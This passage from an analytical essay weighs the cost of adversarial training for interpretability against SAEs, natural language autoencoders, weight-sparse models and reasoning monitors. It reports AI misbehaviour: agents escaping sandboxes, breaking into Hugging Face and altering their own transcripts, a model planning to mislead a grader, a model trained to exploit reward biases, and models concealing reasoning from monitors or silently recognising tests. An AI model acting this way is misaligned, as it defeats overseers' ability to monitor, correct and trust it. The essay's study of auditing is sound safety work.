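On the same chips, a 1% stage would add about eight days to a 90-day pretraining run. The delay could easily cost more than the compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 1.5%, a company of that size would lose about $21 million in revenue by releasing it eight days late, the same as the compute bill for the stage. If the model would raise revenue by 10%, the company would lose more than $140 million. Revenue isn't profit, and some customers would buy later, so these figures are on the high side. A 0.1% stage would take less than a day.

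Adversarial pretraining on the same chips would take the 780 days worked out earlier. Epoch AI expects, for economic reasons, that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and may finish with a better model. To fit the adversarial run into nine months, the developer would need about three times as many chips and would still release the model six months late.

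Finishing in 90 days would take 8.7 times as many chips, even if the work divided perfectly among them. Grok 4's pretraining, which took half of the model's 246 million chip-hours, would need about 57,000 H100s for 90 days. The adversarial version would need about 490,000, a third of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of. So a developer with a data centre that large could train a model of Grok 4's size in 90 days, but a developer whose ordinary run already fills its largest data centre would have nowhere to find the extra chips.

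### A robust copy for auditors only

A developer could avoid the loss of performance by giving customers the ordinary model and using adversarial training only on a copy for auditors. With a 1% stage, the copy would cost the same $21 million. The developer could also use a larger perturbation budget, since customers wouldn't be affected if the copy became worse at arithmetic. But if the developer wanted the audit results before releasing the model, the release would still have to wait for the copy.

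The drawback is that auditors would examine a different model from the one people use. Elimadi's two versions of GPT-2 did almost equally well on the name task but needed circuits of very different sizes to reach 90% faithfulness. An auditor who studied only the robust version would get a neat explanation of the task that left out the many weak connections the ordinary version apparently relies on.

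This is hard to avoid, because adversarial training makes a model tidier by changing how it works. A very short stage would keep the copy close to the original but might not make it much easier to read, while a long stage with a large budget might make it more readable but less informative about the original. A copy trained adversarially from scratch would be the least useful, because it would share no training history with the deployed model. It would also cost another $2.4 billion.

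Auditors could still use the copy to find leads. If they found a suspicious feature or circuit in it, they could look for the same thing in the deployed model, which is much easier than searching without knowing what to look for. Finding nothing in the copy would be weak evidence that the deployed model has no flaws, since adversarial training might have removed them from the copy.

Researchers could use Elimadi's existing models to test how well findings about a robust copy carry over to the original. They could keep only the 1,000 edges of the robust version's circuit in the ordinary version and measure faithfulness. If it came close to the 87% that the ordinary version reaches with its own best 1,000 edges, a copy would be a useful guide to the original. If it were far lower, auditors would have to treat the two as separate models even though they behave alike.

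### How long would the stage have to be?

The cost of an added stage varies by a factor of about 30 across the plausible baselines, which range from 10²⁶ operations to the $2.9 billion run. Going from one attack step to 20 multiplies it by about six. The length of the stage could affect the cost far more than either, and the 1% and 0.1% figures are only illustrations.

If Elimadi's billion tokens were also enough for a frontier model, the stage would be 0.0024% of pretraining and would cost about $50,000. If the stage instead needs about eight tokens per parameter, the ratio used for GPT-2, a trillion-parameter model would need about 8 trillion tokens, or 19% of pretraining. The stage would then cost about $410 million, 20 times as much as the 1% stage.

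The stage might get shorter as models grow. If Canale's exponent of 0.6 held from GPT-2 to a trillion parameters, the stage would need about 27 million tokens instead of a billion. But that exponent comes from simple classification tasks, and reorganising the weak connections throughout a model that writes general text could take much more training.

The experiments suggested earlier, on GPT-2's saved checkpoints and on Pythia models of several sizes, would help show which of these rules is more accurate. Until someone runs them, a developer can't tell whether the compute for a useful adversarial stage would cost less than a car or nearly as much as the rest of the model's training.

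## What else could the same compute buy an auditor?

For a model like Grok 4, an adversarial stage covering 1% of pretraining would cost about $21 million. A developer could instead spend that money on other ways to help auditors. Some improve the tools for reading the deployed model without changing it, so users notice no difference. Others change the model itself, as adversarial training does, and may leave users with worse or slower answers, or higher prices.

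### More and larger sparse autoencoders

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) doesn't change the model being audited. Google DeepMind has released two large sets of SAEs for its open Gemma models. The first, *Gemma Scope* (2024), has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, and each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models covered. *Gemma Scope* puts it at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, which was about 3 × 10²³ operations. The whole set therefore took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $60,000 at the Grok 4 price of about $1 per 10¹⁸ operations.

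A 15% share is more than the roughly 9% that a 1% adversarial stage adds to pretraining compute, but the share should be much lower for a frontier model. An SAE with F features, fitted to a layer with d dimensions, has about 2Fd parameters, and training it takes about 12Fd operations per token. Suppose a trillion-parameter model has layers 16,000 dimensions wide and each SAE has a million features. Training 400 SAEs on 16 billion tokens would then take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the model to collect the activations adds only about 3 × 10²², if all the SAEs are trained on the same activations. The total is about $1.2 million, or 0.5% of pretraining compute. SAEs with ten times as many features would cost about $12 million, and more if they needed more text.

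The second set covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it required training over a trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first set. Google DeepMind gives no figure for compute. If every parameter was trained on 16 billion tokens, training a trillion parameters would take about 10²³ operations, which would still cost only about $100,000. Laboratories don't seem to have published comparable figures for the SAEs they train on their own production models.

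Tools that follow a computation through several layers need more compute. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for the second set, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the number of operations in a straightforward version grows with the square of the number of layers. They reduced this to roughly proportional growth by skipping calculations for inactive features, but the number of parameters still grows with the square. They built tools that connect every layer to all later ones only for models with up to a billion parameters.

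Robust models need SAEs too, so adversarial training adds to the compute an audit requires. An auditor could instead use that extra compute to build better SAEs for the ordinary model. Fitting one of Elimadi's SAEs to GPT-2 took about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the compute for one robust version could have fitted nearly 60 of them. McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs, and SAEs allowed more active features, reconstruct activations better without becoming much less interpretable. A wider SAE on the ordinary GPT-2 might therefore have matched the robust version's 2.65% reduction in error with a small fraction of the compute. It probably wouldn't have reduced the number of active features or shrunk any circuits, since those depend on what the model does.

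SAEs also seem to keep working fairly well after the model is trained further. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the SAEs they had fitted to the pretrained models and trained them briefly on the chat versions' own answers. They cite earlier results suggesting that most features carry over. The effects of an adversarial stage may not last as well.

But more compute doesn't necessarily make SAEs useful to auditors. Researchers have no agreed way to measure an SAE's quality, and McDougall and colleagues list auditing games, in which investigators look for a model's hidden goal, as an open problem.

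### Training a model to describe activations

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced at the start, tackle another weakness of SAEs, which is that someone has to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the details. Write D for the copy of the model that describes an activation h (the describer) and R for the copy that rebuilds it (the rebuilder). Training minimises the average of

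‖h − R(D(h))‖²

The score is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilder recovers from their descriptions in words. It is 0 if the rebuilder always returns the average activation and 1 if it returns every activation perfectly.

This objective doesn't reward readable text. Some early runs produced garbled text even as the score improved, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. That alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. The score grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes much more compute than the last.

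The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 chip-hours, or about $1,150 at $2 per chip-hour. If the cost grows in proportion to model size, the same training would cost about $43,000 for a trillion-parameter model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the full pipeline may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, but even a hundred times this estimate would be $4.3 million, a fifth of the price of the 1% adversarial stage.

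Each activation an auditor reads adds to the cost. The describer writes about 500 tokens per activation, which takes 10¹⁵ operations in a trillion-parameter model. If writing uses chips one sixth as efficiently as training does, each description costs about 0.6 cents. The $21 million for an adversarial stage would therefore pay for descriptions of about 3.5 billion activations, or 50 from each of 70 million conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, and long agent tasks can be many times longer.

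The method has already helped in real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model began writing in it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions also showed signs that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader after breaking a rule, though it never mentioned this in its output.

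The test with a planted hidden motivation lets us compare the descriptions with SAEs. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. An AI investigator had to find the motive that connected these habits. The descriptions improved its success rate, but SAEs did not reliably do so. The SAE features it found matched individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that linked them. In earlier work, SAEs had helped when they were trained on the same documents that taught the target about the biases, but an auditor of a real model may not know which documents matter.

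Descriptions often contain false details, although their general themes are more reliable. Their usefulness also depends heavily on which layer is read. When the researchers read a layer two thirds of the way through the target, the descriptions mentioned some of the target's habits but never the motive. Descriptions also show what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. To check one finding about Opus 4.6, the researchers used SAE features to trace which earlier parts of the text had influenced an answer.

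Adversarial training could therefore complement this method. It made GPT-2's high-faithfulness circuits smaller, which helps with the question that descriptions leave open. It might also make the describer harder to fool. Engstrom and colleagues made one photograph's activations nearly match another's in an ordinary classifier, a trick that would fool a describer. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same trick works on a language model's describer, or whether adversarial training prevents it.

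### Building a model with very few connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers change the model far more than adversarial training does. In an ordinary (dense) network, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so almost everything in one layer affects almost everything in the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

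The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Elimadi's robust GPT-2 needed 1,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness on the name task. The edge counts understate the difference, because each of those edges carries 768 numbers between large components, while an edge in a weight-sparse model is a single weight.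 But closing a quotation is probably easier than the name task.

These circuits are clear enough for researchers to predict mistakes from them. In another task, the model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal over all the earlier tokens. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, and long lists did make the model close too few brackets. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. Finding a flaw by reading the mechanism is close to what a developer wants from an audit.

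*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models tested.

Weight-sparse models are too expensive to use at the frontier. Gao and colleagues report that training and running one takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of comparable ability. Pretraining a model like Grok 4 this way would cost between $25 billion and $245 billion. Adversarial training from the start costs far less and adds nothing to the cost of running the model. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to reach frontier ability, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

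They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators, called bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models.

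A bridged copy has an advantage over the adversarially trained copy considered earlier because it is trained to compute the same things as the deployed model at each layer, and an auditor can test whether a finding about the copy carries over to the deployed model. Explaining a whole frontier model this way would still be too expensive, but Gao and colleagues propose covering only a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

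### The lesson of SoLU

An older attempt shows how a model can look easier to read than it is. In 2022, Anthropic replaced the activation function in a language model's neurons, the rule that turns each neuron's input into its output, with one called SoLU:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

This function multiplies each neuron's input by the exponential of that input, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the neurons' inputs. If one of four neurons has an input of 4 and the others have 0, that neuron's output is about 3.8. If all four have an input of 4, each outputs only 1. A model therefore gets a stronger signal by giving a feature its own neuron than by spreading it over several.

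Many neurons became easier to understand, but Anthropic suspected that other important features had moved into patterns spread across neurons, where they were harder to study than before. A feature can persist as many small values, which later parts of the network can scale up again. *Interpretability isn’t Free*, an essay written in response, quotes Anthropic's warning that looking only at the easily understood neurons could "create a false sense that one understands all the features".

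The essay argues that we should expect such a result. If a network performs best with more concepts than neurons, it can't give each neuron a single meaning and perform equally well at the same size. It must either lose some concepts or hide them. Gorton and Lewis make much the same argument about superposition and robustness. One reader replied that clearer internal divisions might help a network learn, in which case interpretability could come without any loss of performance.

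The same could happen in an adversarially trained model. Elimadi's robust GPT-2 used 26% fewer SAE features on the name task, so an auditor should check whether the missing features moved elsewhere. If they had moved into the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild, the SAE's error would probably have risen, but it fell slightly. This suggests they didn't move there in the layer Elimadi examined, but they could have moved to other layers.

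### Reading what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone with access to this *chain of thought* can read it without special tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is among the easiest such evidence to collect, because the model produces it anyway.

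Investigators have relied on reading transcripts after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (closed test environments) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, based their investigation mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Their 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. The agents had tried to alter their own transcripts, and METR found that they had succeeded in making small changes to about 7% of those it evaluated. OpenAI said that its usual reasoning monitor, which wasn't running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

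Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning the behaviours of large models acting over many steps in complicated settings. The same concern applies to adversarial training, because Elimadi's main evidence comes from a task of completing one-sentence stories.

Developers sometimes have to pay to keep a model's reasoning readable. A small model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its fuller reasoning is easier to monitor, but it usually uses more compute in total. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers called this extra compute the *monitorability tax*. For example, a model half the size that writes three times as many tokens uses 1.5 times the compute per answer. Users get answers of similar quality but may wait longer. The developer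 pays for an adversarial stage once but pays this tax on every answer. If a company spends $10 billion a year on serving customers, a 1% tax would cost it $100 million a year, nearly five times the price of the 1% stage.

The tax may also help auditors less as models improve. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that models could lose their readable reasoning if developers put pressure on it during training or moved to designs that reason in activations instead of words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to control what their reasoning revealed.

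By December, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports on AISI's tests of unreleased models. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, says that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

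Ordinary progress seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over the reasoning it does write down. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

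This strengthens the case for reading activations, because an auditor can't read steps that a model never writes. It strengthens the case for SAEs and natural language autoencoders at least as much as the case for adversarial training. There is some direct evidence for the autoencoders. On 10 of 16 tests of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in more than 5% of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested. On 7 of those 10 tests, the model never said so.

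### The options side by side

No published study seems to directly compare any of these methods with adversarial training. Gemma 3 27B would be a good model for a first comparison because it already has a full set of SAEs and Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for popular open models. Researchers would still need to train a robust version. A billion-token adversarial stage with ten attack steps would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or $1,400 at the Grok 4 rate, close to the $1,150 for the autoencoder's reinforcement learning. If the stage had to be as long relative to the model's size as GPT-2's was, it would cost about $300,000. Researchers could then run the planted-flaw test suggested earlier on both versions, giving investigators equal compute.

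The table covers what researchers have tested so far. For adversarial training, the largest model listed is the largest language model in which anyone has measured the effect on circuits, although researchers have made much larger models robust.

| Method | Extra compute | Lost performance for users | Largest model tested | Evidence from audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | About 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute for over 400 SAEs; perhaps 0.5% for a frontier model | None | Claude Opus 4.6 | Confirmed a finding about Opus 4.6; no reliable help in finding a planted motive |
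| Natural language autoencoders | 576 chip-hours for Gemma 3 27B, plus about 500 tokens per activation read | None | Claude Mythos Preview | Used before two Claude releases; helped to find a planted motive |
| Bridged sparse copy | Not reported | None | Four-layer models | None |
| Reading written reasoning | Only the monitor's own reading, unless the developer pays the monitorability tax | None, or slower answers with the tax | Current frontier models | Main evidence in the July 2026 investigation |
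| Weight-sparse model | 100 to 1,000 times as much, for both training and use | Far less capable for the same compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | None; researchers predicted errors from small circuits |
| Adversarial training | 9% of pretraining for a 1% stage; 770% if used throughout | Greater-Than score fell from 0.671 to 0.442 in the most robust GPT-2 | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | None |

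## Would developers pay for it mainly to make audits easier?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that superposition makes toy networks vulnerable to attack, so they briefly tested whether adversarial training would reduce superposition. For each attack, they picked a feature at random and calculated the most damaging alteration directly from the network's weights. This took far less computation than the gradient steps that a real network would need.

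Superposition fell, but it disappeared only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input. Suppose an input contains one feature at strength 1 and lacks a second. An attack of length 0.8 can change the two strengths from (1, 0) to about (0.43, 0.57), which makes the absent feature look stronger than the present one. A model trained to ignore changes that large would have to ignore much of its input. Elhage and colleagues thought stronger attacks might work better but turned to other approaches because of the "increased cost and complexity" of adversarial training.

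They wanted to be able to list every feature in a model so that they could rule out whole kinds of behaviour, which is more than most auditors need. An auditor who plans to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) anyway could benefit from a partial reduction. Gorton and Lewis, and also Elimadi, later measured some benefit with perturbation budgets of 10% or less. The 2022 trial is therefore only weak evidence against aiming for a partial reduction.

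Since then, no frontier developer seems to have announced that it adversarially trained a model to make it easier to interpret. Developers have used other designs to make language models easier to interpret, as in Anthropic's SoLU models and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, but these were research projects.

### What developers do pay for

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show what drawbacks a developer will accept for a safety measure that demonstrably works. These separate models screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a redesigned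 version that adds only about 1% to compute. It screens every exchange with a simple test on Claude's activations and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

For a company that spends $10 billion a year on serving customers, an overhead of 23.7% would cost about $2.4 billion a year, more than adversarial pretraining would add to a run like Grok 4's. Even a 1% overhead would cost more each year than a 1% adversarial stage. Anthropic was much smaller in early 2025 and never faced a bill that large, but the comparison suggests that a developer could accept the cost of an adversarial stage if it knew what the stage would achieve. Anthropic could measure blocked jailbreaks before deciding whether to pay for the classifiers, and it then had a reason to make them cheaper. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much an adversarial stage would help with audits.

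Interpretability researchers at the large developers are focusing on other work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities don't include training models to be more readable; they are detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and studying how models think and generalise.

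Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading its output may reveal less. Also, after several recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real people and computers, investigators had to try to work out what a model had been "thinking" when it acted. They need tools that work on the model that caused the incident, because an adversarially trained copy made afterwards might no longer contain whatever led the model to act that way.

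Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for safety, with experiments to check progress. Smaller circuits would help most with the reverse-engineering that both teams now give less priority. But a team that judges methods by experiment has good reason to run the planted-flaw test, which has not yet been done for adversarial training.

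### Could protection against misuse share the bill?

The best commercial argument for adversarial training is that it might also make a model harder to jailbreak. If a developer would pay $15 million for that alone, easier audits would need to be worth only $6 million to justify a $21 million training stage.

However, training against jailbreaks can be much cheaper than this. Mazeika and colleagues used 128 chip-hours to train a seven-billion-parameter model to resist attacks made of real text. If compute grows in proportion to parameters, the same training for a trillion-parameter model would cost less than $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A frontier developer would want to cover many more kinds of attack, but even a hundred times as much training would cost less than $4 million. A developer interested only in jailbreaks would have little reason to pay for the longer stage.

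The two goals also require different training. A model might learn to refuse harmful requests under attack by changing only a small part of its computation, which would do little to help auditors. Elimadi's recipe trains on ordinary text, and the experiment used GPT-2, which doesn't refuse requests, so it couldn't show whether the recipe prevents jailbreaks.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if developers could see inside their models, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time. The redesigned classifiers are a modest step in this direction, since they catch jailbreaks partly by reading activations. They do so without adversarial training, which weakens the case for sharing the cost of that training.

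The argument is stronger for developers who publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers, so any protection has to be in the weights. Users may be able to remove the robustness by retraining the model, but that takes more work than leaving out a classifier. If one of these developers already planned a long adversarial training stage on general text, it could offer auditors a more readable model at almost no extra cost.

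### Competition and customers

A developer that makes its model worse or slower to release risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Amodei warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

Adversarial training might remove knowledge that standard tests barely measure. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain knowledge about people who are only modestly well known, and who probably appear less than once in every million tokens. Superposition works best for such rare features, so if robust training reduced it, obscure facts could be among the first things a model lost. Customers who use the model for specialised work might notice the loss before the developer did.

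Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect the first small reduction in superposition to cost very little. Suppose that ordinary training settles on the amount of superposition s* that gives the lowest loss. The loss curve is flat at its lowest point, so close to s* the loss is approximately

L(s) ≈ L(s*) + ½c(s − s*)²

where c is a constant. If the curve kept this shape, removing a tenth of the superposition would raise the loss by only a hundredth as much as removing all of it. A developer could then buy some readability for almost nothing in lost performance.

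Across Elimadi's robust versions of GPT-2, the number of active features fell roughly in proportion to performance at comparing years, so there is little sign that early reductions sacrificed less performance than later ones. But active features aren't a direct measure of superposition, and comparing years isn't a direct measure of loss on general text, so the argument could still be right.

Some developers may already be getting part of the benefit from mixture-of-experts models, which they chose for efficiency. These models activate only some blocks of neurons for each token, so a developer can add neurons without using more compute per token. Elhage and colleagues expect such models to have less superposition because the extra neurons reduce the need to pack features together. If they are right, adversarial training would have less left to improve in these models.

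A developer can avoid the loss of performance by adversarially training only a copy for auditors. The delay also looks tolerable. Anthropic has volunteered to delay a pretraining run by six weeks, while a 1% stage would add about eight days to a 90-day run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because other research would continue. A developer willing to wait six weeks for safety could presumably wait eight days for a better audit, if it had good evidence that the audit would be better.

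Readable models might attract customers. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, and that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. But a bank needs an explanation that its staff and customers can follow. Adversarial training is far from providing that, since even the robust GPT-2's circuit for choosing between two names has 1,000 edges at 90% faithfulness.

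Adversarial training might also help with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. Adversarial training would be particularly prone to this problem, because applicants are no better able than the developer to tell whether it improves audits.

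### Would new rules change the incentive?

Auditing rules will give developers a reason to pay for readable internals only if auditors examine those internals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until 31 December 2026 to form internal teams that monitor the safety of their models and to hire outside auditors to do the same. The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

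None of the reported terms requires a company to give auditors access to a model's activations or to build models that are easier to interpret. Standards for internal controls are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), and may provide more detail. The companies will therefore have to hire their auditors before those standards exist.

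An outside review can also be done without examining the model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A model that was easier to audit would have helped the reviewers only by improving the evidence in the report. They expect different terms for future reviews, and Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators embedded in the company.

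Amodei now wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier developer, with roughly the same access as employees, and to require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. With that access, the evaluators could presumably use the company's interpretability tools. But their main job would be to judge whether its safety practices are adequate and work as described. That wouldn't oblige the company to make its models more readable.

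The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither this provision nor Amodei's proposal would require adversarial training or interpretable models. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This could give developers a stronger incentive to make audits easier than the evaluators would, because a developer that has to pay for the damage has more to gain from finding a flaw before release. Amodei also wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. A court might decide that reasonable care includes examining a model's internals, but it is unlikely to expect adversarial training while the benefit is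 unproven.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would give auditors more time. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A developer could spend that time adversarially training a copy and auditing it, and release the ordinary model to customers in the meantime. If the copy used all the chips from a 90-day pretraining run like Grok 4's, each day would cost about $2.7 million:

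| Length of adversarial stage | Share of pretraining tokens covered | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.8% | $38 million |
| 60 days | 7.7% | $163 million |
| 90 days | 11.5% | $245 million |

The first row matches the 14-day wait that Anthropic has agreed to try voluntarily. The stage would have to be shorter than that, because auditors would need some of the time to examine the copy. If the stage were as long relative to the model's size as GPT-2's, it would take nearly 150 days, too long to fit in the wait. The wait also doesn't make the compute cheaper, because the developer could use the same chips for other work.

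A law could create a more direct incentive by setting a target for audits, such as finding a certain share of the flaws planted in a test copy of the model. Developers could then choose the cheapest way to meet it, whether adversarial training or better tools for reading an ordinary model. In 2025, Amodei argued that it was too early to require companies to examine their models' internals because nobody knew what such a law should ask for. He preferred requiring them to disclose how they use interpretability to test their models. His objection applies even more strongly to a law requiring a particular training method.

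### What price would be reasonable?

A developer that cares only about its own costs should pay for adversarial training if the expected savings from better audits exceed the price. Let q be the probability that a model has a serious flaw that other checks have missed, Δ the increase in the probability that the audit finds it, and H the cost to the developer if nobody finds it before release. If the developer can fix whatever the audit finds, the training is worth a price C when

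q × Δ × H > C

Suppose that q is 10% and that adversarial training raises the audit's chance of success by five percentage points. The training then prevents one serious failure for every 200 models, so the failure has to cost at least 200 times as much as the training:

| Plan for a model like Grok 4 | Cost | Failure must cost the developer at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% stage on a copy | $2.1 million | $420 million |
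| 1% stage on a copy | $21 million | $4.2 billion |
| 1% stage on the released model | $59 million | $12 billion |
| Stage as long as GPT-2's, relative to model size | $410 million | $82 billion |
| Adversarial training throughout pretraining | $1.9 billion | $380 billion |

The third row includes $17 million to offset a 1% increase in removable loss and $21 million for an eight-day delay to a model that would raise revenue by 1.5%. The last two rows include only the cost of compute. The values of q and Δ are guesses, and doubling either would halve the figures in the last column. The public may bear much of the harm from a failure, so a plan can be worthwhile for society even when it isn't for the developer. Liability for that harm would bring the developer's interests closer to society's.

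Comparing adversarial training with other methods is a stricter test. In the exercise with a hidden motivation, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised the success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. Even at a high estimate of $4.3 million for a trillion-parameter model, that is less than $500,000 per percentage point. To match this, a 0.1% adversarial stage would have to add four or five points, and a 1% stage more than 40. This standard may be too demanding, because the easiest flaws are found first and later gains usually cost more. But a developer should at least buy the autoencoders first, then measure how much adversarial training adds.

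Measuring convincingly whether adversarial training makes audits easier would take many attempts. If auditors with the best existing tools find 15% of planted flaws in the ordinary model, researchers would need about 900 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 30% would take only about 120 on each. AI investigators could make most of these attempts, but researchers would have to spread them over many flaws and several training runs, since repeated attempts on one model could reflect a quirk of that model.

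Researchers would also have to show that what auditors find in a copy is true of the deployed model. For a released model, the benefit would have to last through reinforcement learning, and ordinary performance could fall only slightly. If a robust model met these conditions and raised the success rate five points above what the best tools achieve on ordinary models, a developer could reasonably pay a few million dollars for a short stage. A $21 million stage would make sense for a developer that could lose several billion dollars from a serious failure. Adversarial training throughout pretraining would need far larger gains, or another purpose that justified most of its cost.

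The experiment itself is already reasonable to fund. Even at the highest estimate, training the robust version of Gemma 3 27B suggested earlier would cost less than 2% as much as a 1% stage on a frontier model, though the audits would cost extra. A single company may hesitate to fund it because competitors could also use the published result, so a government institute or a group of developers might be a more natural sponsor.
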